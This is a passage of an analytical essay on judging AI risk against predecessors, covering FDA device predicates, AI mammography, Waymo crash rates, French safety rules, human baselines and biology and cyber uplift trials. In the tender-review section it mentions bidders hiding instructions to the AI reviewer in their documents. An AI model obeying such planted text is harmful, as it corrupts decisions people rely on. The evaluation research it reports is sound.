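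In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) modeled the time from authorization to recall for Windecker's 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them. The raw figures suggest an explanation that Lee and colleagues did not adjust for.

| Type of device | Devices | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
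| Summary states there was no clinical study | 218 | 7.8% |
| Summary does not say | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software alone | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

Whether a device includes hardware matters more than whether it has a clinical study. Many "AI devices" are scanners or other machines with an AI feature, and they can fail in ways that have nothing to do with AI. The recalls Lin and colleagues list include ones for a cracked probe handle, a faulty locking mechanism and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. Large public companies make many of these machines. If the machines also tend to reach the market without a clinical study, hardware could account for much of the pattern Lee and colleagues found.

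When Ren and colleagues included hardware and about 30 other characteristics in their model, the effect of clinical evidence on recalls shrank. For a typical radiology machine with AI software and no reported safety problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study, 4.9% if it had none and 5.4% if this information was missing from the summary. The rate of recall was 1.39 times as high when the information was missing as when there was a study, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no effect. Their method is also designed to pull weak effects toward zero, which could partly explain why the effect shrank.

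Neither study can show that clinical testing prevents recalls, because careful companies may both run more clinical studies and build better products. The evidence is compatible with a modest benefit from testing, but the raw threefold difference almost certainly exaggerates it.

Ren and colleagues also found more recalls among devices with reports of usage problems, where people had not used the device as the manufacturer expected. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with such reports. This pattern fits the concern about how clinicians use AI, but the reports included manufacturers' own safety notices, which may describe the same event as the recall.

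Recalls are also likely to miss the failures that are most specific to AI. If a model overlooks a few more tumors at one hospital than at another, each miss looks like an ordinary diagnostic error.

### From a stroke alert to a family of predicates

Some AI devices start without a predicate. Viz.AI's ContaCT searches CT scans for signs of a blocked large artery in the brain and alerts a stroke specialist by phone. The FDA authorized it through De Novo review in February 2018, after Viz.AI submitted evidence about the software itself. In one test, the company compared the software's results on 300 scans with the readings of two neuroradiologists.

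The authorization made ContaCT available as a predicate, and later in 2018 the FDA cleared Aidoc's BriefCase by comparison with it. Both programs move urgent scans to the front of the queue, but ContaCT looks for blocked arteries, while BriefCase looks for suspected bleeding in the brain. The difference matters for treatment because a clot-dissolving drug that can save a patient with a blockage can kill one with a bleed. ContaCT's accuracy with blockages was no evidence that BriefCase could recognize bleeding.

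BriefCase became a family of products, and Aidoc could name its own earlier devices as predicates. Wu and colleagues recorded several such steps but did not trace every link back to ContaCT. One version extended the intended users from radiologists to medical professionals in general. Another had a larger training dataset and a new desktop application. A third, also trained on more data, is used to detect broken ribs.

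Harvey objects to how broadly the FDA groups such software. He writes that one product code covers both a program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and one that looks for aneurysms on CT scans of the head, "simply because they both triage". The two programs work with different images, and missing an aneurysm has different consequences from missing a collapsed lung. Describing devices too broadly also let a drug screen serve as a predicate for software that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders.

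The case for the grouping is that the programs have the same effect on care. Triage software changes the order in which doctors read scans, and a doctor still reads every one. If the software misses a bleed, the scan keeps its usual place in the queue. If it raises a false alarm, other patients wait a little longer. These risks are modest, while an earlier alert can matter a great deal in a stroke. Requiring a new trial for each body part would have kept useful programs off the market for years.

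The safety record gives this argument some support. Lin and colleagues found 489 reports of adverse events for the 691 devices they studied, of which 458 were malfunctions, 30 were injuries and one was a death. The low recall rate for software without hardware also gives it some support, although both figures leave out failures that nobody reported.

Triage software also has better protection against predicate creep than surgical mesh did. When a manufacturer compares its program with expert readings of the same scans, as Viz.AI did, those readings are a fixed standard, as the laboratory instrument is for blood glucose meters. But the public often cannot check the results, because only 183 of the 505 clinical studies in Windecker's sample came with a figure for sensitivity, the share of true cases that the device catches.

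The argument is weakest where it assumes that doctors will read an unflagged scan as carefully as before. If they treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, a miss by the software becomes more dangerous than having no software. This is more likely when some users are not trained to read the scan. Product codes and accuracy tests do not measure this effect on users, so someone has to study how doctors read scans when they have the software.

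### Generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text or images, is harder to fit into this system because the range of possible inputs and outputs is too large to test. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive around September 2026 that the FDA had not yet authorized a generative AI device.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives a different account. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, reports that in December 2025 the agency gave 510(k) clearance to an UpDoc product that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. The two accounts may differ only because they use different definitions of a generative device. Innolitics says UpDoc's language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol determines the medical content. A company could plausibly compare that protocol with an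 older, non-AI device, but the comparison would not cover what the language model might output to a patient.

In August 2026, the FDA (2026) stated that generative devices may introduce "unique risks" compared with both traditional software and other AI devices. A device whose risks raise different questions of safety and effectiveness would fail the equivalence test. The agency asked for public comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is not guidance and does not change policy. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, healthcare providers and companies sent hundreds of responses.

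Some generative products are reaching patients in the meantime. An FDA pilot called TEMPO exempts participants from premarket authorization while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioral therapy over the phone with an AI voice agent. In the discussion paper, the FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterward. The Institute of Medicine was open to a similar trade in 2011, but only with much better surveillance than the FDA had then.

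The paper's main proposal is to assess a generative device somewhat as medicine assesses a doctor. The device would first take standardized tests of medical knowledge, safe behavior and performance across patient groups. The manufacturer would then check it in more realistic conditions, from past cases up to a prospective study if the risk justified one. Innolitics reports that the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice" when a question has no single right answer.

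That second option would use the median clinician as the predecessor instead of an older device. Reviewers could then make a comparison even when no similar product exists, but someone would first have to measure how often the median clinician is wrong.

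## When comparison with a predecessor is sound

Medical device law shows how comparisons go wrong, but some comparisons are good evidence. The argument that a new system is acceptable because it is no riskier than its predecessor works when five conditions hold:

1. Someone has measured the harm the predecessor does.
2. People accept that harm for reasons that still apply.
3. The new system does the same task in the same setting.
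4. It causes the same kinds of harm.
5. The comparison takes into account how much people will use it.

Many medical predicates fail as a basis for comparison because nobody measured how they performed in patients. The condition that people accept the predecessor's risk is easier to overlook. They may accept it only because nothing safer exists, and that reason disappears once something safer does. Surgeons gave up the first metal-on-metal hips as better designs became available, yet those hips remained lawful predicates. The setting can also change while the task stays the same. The Therac-25's software did the same job as before, but in a machine without the interlocks that had kept its errors from causing harm.

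A comparison requires fewer assumptions if the conclusion is only that switching to a new system reduces harm. The new system must really replace the old one and do less harm, but it doesn't matter whether anyone should have accepted the old level. This is often enough for a hospital choosing between two ways of reading scans, since it mainly needs to know which is better. That isn't enough for a regulator deciding whether to allow something people could do without, because the regulator needs to know whether the risk is acceptable, which a comparison with a predecessor can't show by itself.

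### Harm per use and total harm

Most comparisons measure harm per use, such as errors per case or crashes per mile. Total harm also depends on the number of uses.

Suppose a clinic handles 1,000 cases a year and makes a mistake in 2% of them, or 20 cases. New software makes mistakes in only 1% of cases, but it is so cheap and convenient that the clinic now handles 10,000 cases a year and makes 100 mistakes. If the average mistake is as harmful as before, total harm has grown fivefold even though the error rate has halved. In general, total harm falls only if use grows by a smaller factor than the error rate shrinks, which in this example means the clinic would have to handle fewer than 2,000 cases.

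This calculation leaves out what would have happened to the other 9,000 people. If they would have gone without help, and 3% would have come to similar harm as a result, the old arrangement led to 290 cases of harm (20 + 270) and the new one to 100. If they didn't need the service, the extra 80 mistakes are a real loss. The error rate is the same in both cases, so someone has to find out who the new users are to judge which is closer to the truth.

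### Mammography in Sweden

The best of the three comparisons considered here is a randomized trial of breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 105,934 Swedish women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other, AI software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect suspicious areas.

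The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. They are a good measure of harm because they include the cancers that screening missed. The counts below come partly from ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
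|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Before the analysis, the researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so AI-supported reading would pass if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a plausible range of 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed. The best estimate is 11 fewer interval cancers among about 53,000 women, but the results don't rule out about 17 more. In return, radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

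The larger share of cancers found at screening is harder to interpret. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Chance may explain part of the gap, and the software probably helped radiologists find some tumors years before they would have caused symptoms. But some of the extra tumors might never have caused illness, and finding those raises the detection figure without helping anyone. This is less worrying because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and the share found at screening did not rise for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. Interval cancers avoid the problem, so they are the better basis for the comparison.

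The trial meets most of the conditions unusually well. The researchers measured the predecessor's harm at the same time, in the same screening program and on similar women. Screening programs also invite women on a schedule, so cheaper reading is unlikely to increase use tenfold. But the conclusion applies only to the arrangement they tested, in which at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so it is not evidence that software can replace both radiologists.

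It may not carry over to another country either. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's software found 54.1% of cancers in 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, while the first human reader found 43.7%. When researchers ran the software at 12 sites without letting it affect care, they had to recalibrate the threshold for flagging a scan because the new data differed from the old. The British percentages are much lower than the Swedish ones, probably because the British study followed women for 39 months and counted more of the cancers that appeared later. Comparing the Swedish AI figure with the British human one would therefore make the AI look far better than it is.

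### Driverless cars and the average driver

Nobody randomly assigns people to driverless cars, so researchers have to estimate the human crash rate from public records. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and estimated mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary by district. Through June 2026, its cars had 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or 82% fewer.

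Location has a large effect on the benchmark. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's San Francisco cars have 90% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in that city, but only 66% fewer than human drivers in Phoenix.

Waymo also raises the human rate to account for unreported crashes, because federal researchers estimate that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be roughly 2.6 and the overall reduction about 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human figures for serious injuries, for lack of a good estimate, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse on that measure than they are.

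The two rates must also use the same unit. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash but two crashed vehicles in 200 miles. A driverless fleet's crash rate is based on how many of its own vehicles crash, so it should be compared with the number of human-driven vehicles that crash per mile. Comparing it with the number of crashes per mile would make an equally safe fleet look twice as dangerous in this example.

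An independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even minor scrapes, so the researchers counted only the crashes they judged an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They counted 64 for Waymo's driverless cars, 68% fewer than for human drivers over the same distance. That implies about 200 crashes for human drivers, so even if the researchers had wrongly excluded another 64 Waymo crashes, Waymo's cars would still have had 36% fewer.

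The IIHS results vary more by city. Waymo had 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Those figures include crashes without injuries, so they don't necessarily conflict with Waymo's. Across all cities, IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's later figure.

There is less evidence about the worst crashes. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths alone, and its cars had only about 3 crashes involving death or serious injury. With so few crashes, the true rate could be nearly three times the observed rate, but that would still be about 85% below the human rate.

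A more basic dispute is about which human drivers to compare with. The average driver includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* objects that it also includes people in old cars without modern safety features. Old cars explain little of the difference, though. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent models. Nobody has a similar figure for sober, attentive drivers, because no public data show how many miles they drive. Adequate public data are also lacking for taxi and ride-hailing drivers, the most direct predecessors of robotaxis.

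The average driver is the right benchmark for a city that wants to know whether replacing ordinary driving with Waymo's cars would reduce injuries. It is less useful to a careful driver deciding whether to take a Waymo, because that driver's own risk is probably below average.

Waymo also argues that extra driving caused by its service would increase crashes overall only if its cars raised total mileage by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. This figure doesn't follow from its crash rates. The effect on crashes depends on how many miles its cars drive for each human-driven mile they replace. At 18% of the human injury-crash rate, the break-even point is 1 ÷ 0.18, or about 5.6 miles. If Waymo's cars replaced all human driving, total mileage could therefore rise more than fivefold before there were more injuries. But a ride for someone who would otherwise have stayed at home replaces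 no driving, so it adds some risk however good the car is. The miles that robotaxis drive empty between passengers also count. The trade group NetChoice reports that Waymo's paid rides grew tenfold in two years, to more than 500,000 a week, but the effect on injuries depends on how those passengers would otherwise have traveled.

Waymo decides whether new software is safe enough before releasing it, using a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. It uses the crash record afterward as a check and does not treat the comparison as proof that its cars are safe enough. The crash record combines many software versions, so it describes the current one only to the extent that the versions behave alike.

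### How French regulators choose a predecessor

The European transport rule GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", deals directly with the choice of predecessor. French law uses a close variant called GAME, "globally at least equivalent", which has applied to metros and trams since a 2003 decree. STRMTG, the government agency responsible for their safety, explains the rule in its guide *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022).

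Companies can compare a new system with a "reference system" where no recognized standard covers the matter. The reference must have run for at least two years without an accident or near miss that revealed a safety defect. It must do a comparable job under comparable conditions, so a metro needs another metro as its reference. The company has to identify and assess every difference between the two systems, and account for standards that have changed since the reference was built. Innovations with no reference system need an explicit analysis of their risks.

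These rules close some of the gaps in the 510(k) process. STRMTG states that equivalence to an unsafe system cannot justify putting a new one into service, whereas a medical device as bad as its predicate can still be cleared. Showing that each part is safe is not enough, because the parts must also work safely together.

"Globally" means that a company can make up for a weakness in one part of the system with a strength in another. But hitting fewer pedestrians cannot make up for a higher risk of derailment, because the agency examines accidents that can injure many people separately from those that injure one. A tram company also can't take credit for the car trips its tram will replace, even though people who switch from cars to trams do become safer. Driving is so much more dangerous that this credit would let even a poor tram pass, and the agency expects that allowing it would make future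 systems less safe.

The two-year requirement is weaker than it sounds. By a common statistical rule of thumb, two years without an accident rule out only rates above about 1.5 a year. Counting near misses helps because they are more common than accidents, but a slow or rare failure could still go unnoticed. The three surgical meshes whose recalls Zargar and Carr traced had been on sale for three to five years, so a two-year rule would not have excluded them as predicates.

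France has a similar requirement for automated road transport. Its ecology ministry says such a system's overall safety must at least match the existing level or that of comparable services. The guide's ban on counting car trips would not help a regulator here, because a driverless car is a car. The regulator would still have to decide whether to compare it with the average driver or with someone closer to a professional.

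### An AI reviewer of government tenders

In the third comparison, nobody knows the right answers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot system for evaluating companies' bids for government contracts. Normally, two people score each bid independently, then resolve their differences by discussion or with a third person's help. The pilot replaced one of the two scorers with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now well out of date.

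Lee and colleagues prepared 200 synthetic cases and had both a pair of humans and a human-AI pair assess them. The human pair was inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and the human-AI pair 2.8%. They concluded that the human-AI pair was no worse and that governments could safely adopt the arrangement.

A sample of 200 is too small to support that conclusion, unless "no worse" allows for a large increase in inconsistency. The rates must come from a finer measure than a count of inconsistent cases, such as an average over several scores, because 2.8% of 200 is 5.6 cases. Treating them as counts still gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5 percentage points in the AI's favor to 3.1 points against it, and at the unfavorable end inconsistency would have doubled. If the two arrangements were equally consistent, a study would need about 4,600 cases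 in each to have an 80% chance of ruling out a one-point rise. A finer measure, or an analysis that accounts for both pairs having seen the same cases, could need fewer, but probably not as few as 200.

The researchers allowed a tolerance of 5%. This would let inconsistency rise from 3% to 8% if applied to the difference between the pairs. They also compared the new pair's own rate of 2.8% with the 5% tolerance, which tests absolute risk. The new pair would have passed that test even if the old pair had been inconsistent only 1% of the time.

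A larger sample would still measure only agreement, and agreement is not correctness. Suppose a human reviewer wrongly judges 10% of bids. An AI that copied the human perfectly would never disagree, and would never catch a mistake. Another AI that wrongly judged only 5% of bids, independently of the human, would disagree in 14% of cases:

**(10% × 95%) + (5% × 90%) = 14%**

The second AI is much more useful, because both reviewers would be wrong about the same bid only 0.5% of the time. Yet it would score far worse on consistency. The purpose of a second reviewer is to disagree when the first is wrong, so a low rate of disagreement can be a bad sign.

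Lee and colleagues sensibly avoided training the AI on past tender decisions, which would have inflated its agreement with human reviewers. They also acknowledge that tenders have no definitive correct scores, but some errors are clear regardless. Since the cases were synthetic, the researchers could have planted defects in them, such as a missing certificate or prices that don't add up, and counted how many each pair caught.

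The comparison also has trouble meeting the other conditions. Real bidders might learn to write for the software, or hide instructions to it in their documents, which would not work on a human reviewer. One model reviewing every tender could repeat the same bias against a company each time, whereas human reviewers would vary more. Procurement policy accepts review by two humans, but nobody tested whether that acceptance extends to these new kinds of error.

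### Human baselines in AI evaluation

Many claims that AI matches or beats people rest on benchmarks, sets of test questions with known answers. The human baseline is the score of people who took the same test. *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 such baselines with a checklist and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to reliably measure differences between people and models.

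A later experiment shows how much the test conditions can matter. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 reports on benchmarks that ask questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human baseline, and only one stated a time limit for the people it tested. The researchers then had 153 people answer questions from ten of these benchmarks. People who saw an image for 80 milliseconds and read the question only afterward got 66.9% right, while people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81.0%. Of the 20 AI models the researchers tested, 13 beat people under the first conditions but only 6 under the second.

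Even the more generous conditions may underrate people. On one benchmark that asks about tiny details in large images, the published human score was 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues measured 60.6% at best. The two tests differed in their questions and format, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Much of the gap probably arose because people in the experiment could not zoom in. Kang and colleagues recommend showing the question first, not limiting viewing time, and letting people zoom when the details matter.

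A human baseline for judging risk should consist of the people who would otherwise do the job, with the tools and time they normally have. Volunteers who can't zoom in on an image are a poor substitute for a radiologist who can, and a weak baseline makes the AI look like a safer replacement than it is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, asks developers to state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them and what resources they could use. It also asks developers without a human baseline to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and to provide another point of reference, such as expert judgment.

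## Measuring the risk an AI model adds to the world before AI

A program that reads mammograms has one job, so researchers can compare it with the people who did that job before. A general-purpose model drafts emails, writes code and answers biology questions, and has no single predecessor whose record of harm analysts could look up. Instead, they take one harmful use at a time and ask how much the model adds to what people could already do. They often measure this against a pre-AI baseline, meaning the world without modern AI systems.

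### Six steps for one kind of misuse

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for making this comparison. The steps are based on threat modeling, which security specialists use to work out who might attack a computer system and how. The paper is about open models, whose weights anyone can download, but its method works for other models too.

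The table applies the steps to spear phishing, in which a scammer sends an email tailored to the victim. The last column gives Kapoor and colleagues' assessment of Hazell's 2023 study of scammers who use language models to write such emails.

| Step | Question about phishing | Did Hazell answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would send the emails, and how would they use the model? | Yes |
| 2. Existing risk | How much harm does phishing do without the model? | Partly |
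| 3. Existing defenses | How well do email filters and other protections work? | No |
| 4. Marginal risk | Does the model help scammers get past those defenses? | No |
| 5. New defenses | How easily could defenders adapt? | Partly |
| 6. Uncertainty | What does the analysis assume, and what if that is wrong? | No |

Hazell clearly described the threat of low-skilled scammers who plan a campaign and leave the writing to a model. The study also included examples of successful scams, but it had no estimate of the overall damage from phishing and little information on how well existing filters stop it.

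The filters matter because they can catch a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it. But if a model lets scammers send more emails, more will get through even if the filters work equally well on both kinds, so the fourth step also has to account for the number of attempts.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in all but one, a study of AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A study of disinformation estimated how much models reduce the cost of writing propaganda, but not the cost of distributing it, which is probably larger. A study of biological weapons did not compare the model's help with information already on the internet.

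They stressed that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong. The six studies had not shown that open models add risk, but that doesn't mean the added risk was small. Anyone who treats "not shown" as "low" is assuming that the people who are worried bear the burden of proof.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to two misuses and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for finding security flaws in software, because attackers had long used automated tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They found a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images, even though people had long made these with Photoshop, because someone with no editing skill could now make them of a specific person with an adapted model. Their conclusion about security flaws dates from February 2024 and no longer applies, because models have since become much better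 at hacking.

The framework's creators acknowledge that it does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks, so it cannot settle whether to release the model, and that it covers only misuses somebody has thought of.

### The search engine as a baseline

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues advised California's policymakers to focus on marginal risk, and gave search engines as an example of the earlier technology. Bommasani was a lead author of both the California report and the six-step framework.

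The advice follows from the state of the evidence. Some harms from AI are well established, including scams, bias and sexual images made without consent. For others, such as AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, the evidence was growing but still unclear. Experts looking at the same evidence disagreed about whether society-wide harm was decades or months away. They can test the narrower question of what a model adds beyond a search engine.

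Because the evidence was inconclusive, Bommasani and colleagues wanted policies that would produce more of it, without waiting for the answer. The new evidence would come from public disclosure, outside testing and reports of harm after release.

A search engine is a good baseline for finding facts but a weaker one for help with a problem, since it can't look at a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong. Even if everything a model knows is online, the model may still add risk by helping people use that information. The California report itself noted that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and that Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they were needed.

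### Uplift trials

An uplift trial directly measures what people can do with a model's help. It gives some people a model and others only older tools, then compares how well they do. A model's high test score does not show this. A researcher who helped run one such trial wrote in a post for the AI evaluation group METR (2026) that the reason for it was that models were beating experts on biology tests, but nobody knew whether they would help a novice in a real laboratory.

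*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and longest trial of its kind when it was published. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They gave everyone four hours of training in using AI, then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet alone. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the work of making a virus, with goals but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

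The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a large effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The completion rate with AI could plausibly have been anywhere from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate.

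Other results suggest a modest benefit. On one task, growing human cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more of the AI group than the internet group reached the step. The researchers also combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main measure, but it uses much more of the data. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

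AI helped far more when the work was done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems and up to 13 hours to solve them. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the tests had scores from experts who worked without AI, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. But only ten people answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, so the result depends heavily on how those ten used the models. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that people could learn to get better results from them.

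The two trials used different kinds of task, which could explain much of the gap between their results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing estimates from written tests with those from laboratory work. A model can supply missing knowledge much more easily than hands-on laboratory skill, and an attacker would need both.

The risk an AI model adds can also depend on the type of weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon trial in which people with limited scientific training wrote attack plans, some with an AI model and others with a search engine. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which tool each writer had used. The trial confirmed a material benefit from AI for radiological weapons, but not for chemical, biological or nuclear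 ones.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a small pilot, argues that trials should describe in detail how AI changes what people do rather than aim for a yes-or-no answer. That detail would help explain why a model is useful, but a company deciding whether to release one also needs to know how large the effect is. Companies already use small trials for this purpose. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) draws on one with 20 participants, though that trial compared the company's model with a competitor's.

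### Keeping AI out of the control group

People in the control group of an uplift trial can open a chatbot on their phones, whereas control patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies, and one expected this access to make cheating a much bigger problem than in drug trials.

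When people in the control group secretly use AI, the study makes AI look less dangerous than it is. Suppose people succeed 10% of the time without AI and 20% of the time with it. If 30% of the control group uses AI, that group's success rate rises to 13%, and AI appears to multiply the success rate by a little over 1.5 instead of 2.

Hong and colleagues gave participants laptops and blocked AI tools on both the devices and the network, including AI summaries in search engines. Four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasionally using AI to help them study. Excluding them did not change the conclusions, although others may have used AI without reporting it. Zhang and colleagues relied more on trust, telling the control group to use a search setting that leaves out AI summaries. They could not rule out that people used models elsewhere.

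Even if researchers perfectly blocked the control group from using AI, the group would represent people searching an older internet without AI, which hardly anyone does now. That comparison can measure what AI has added since it arrived, but it can't predict what would happen if a single company withheld its model, because people would still have all the others. The reconstruction of the older internet is also imperfect, since ordinary web pages now contain AI-written text.

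People working "without AI" always use some other tool instead. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that programmers had code-completion software before they had AI assistants. The interviewees recommended that researchers specify which technology the model is meant to displace. Another interviewee feared a "boiling frog" problem, in which small shifts in the reference point from one comparison to the next hide a large change in what people can do. Medical devices drifted from their original predicates in much the same way.

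The model can also change during a trial. One interviewee described a model that began refusing requests it had previously answered. In the last weeks of Hong and colleagues' trial, participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Both are now well out of date, so the results are weak evidence about what a novice could do today. Repeating the trial with current models would mean recruiting new participants.

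### Novices and experts

Most of these trials recruit novices, because a major worry is that AI will give dangerous skills to many more people. But a trial of novices can miss what experts gain. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained scientists may benefit more, since they can recognize a wrong answer and know what to ask next.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that states and other well-resourced groups may gain less from AI in relative terms because they are already capable, yet a small improvement could matter more in their hands. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.4%, and an expert's from 20% to 25%. The novice's chance quadruples while the expert's rises by only a quarter, but over 1,000 attempts by each group, novices would succeed 3 more times and experts 50 more times. Novices would add more successes only if they made at least 17 times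 as many attempts. A fourfold effect in a novice trial can therefore represent less added risk than a much smaller relative effect among experts.

There is little evidence on how much AI models help experts. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), only Anthropic runs uplift trials with experts, and others can't replicate the results. Researchers also can't recruit real attackers, so they rely on students and professionals, whose motives are different. Each trial tests only one or a few routes to harm, so finding no effect on one route doesn't rule out an effect on another.

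### Estimating a scenario with and without AI

An uplift trial measures the chance that an attempt succeeds. AI could also increase the number of people who try, how often they try and how much damage they do. A trial can't measure those effects, because the researchers decide how many people take part and nobody gets hurt. Quantitative risk modeling covers them, but it relies more on estimates than on experiments.

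Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each one, they estimated the expected loss in a year:

**expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success**

The estimates without AI came from past incidents, police and industry data, and expert review. The estimates with AI came from asking how each quantity would change if a model could solve a particular task in one of two benchmarks, which test whether AI can solve hacking puzzles and find or exploit flaws in real software. Because the formula multiplies the four quantities, the expected loss would slightly more than double if AI raised each by 20%.

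The estimates suggested that the best AI of October 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was for phishing, because AI can write personalized emails and gather information about victims. This supports Hazell's concern, and the risk model includes the volume of attacks as well as their success rate. But neither benchmark measures the ability to deceive people, so the largest estimated increase is also one of the least well supported.

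The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by top state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies. This was partly because AI tools might mislead or hinder skilled attackers, and partly because of a flaw in the method. Human experts would have taken too long to estimate every quantity, so Murray and colleagues had nine experts estimate one scenario and used Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different experts, to produce estimates at scale. Claude often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which excluded the rare, very costly outcomes and lowered the average. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts estimated much larger increases in risk than Claude did.

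The baseline is also uncertain, because criminals don't publish their failed attacks and companies often hide the successful ones. Even figures a year or two old may be out of date, since criminals change their methods. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. The models are more useful for finding where experts disagree. Two experts who expect different losses can check whether they disagree about the number of attackers, their chance of success or the damage.

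AI's abilities have also improved quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the hacking puzzles in 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% in 2025. Today's models are far more capable, so the October 2025 estimates probably understate the current risk.

### Percentages and amounts

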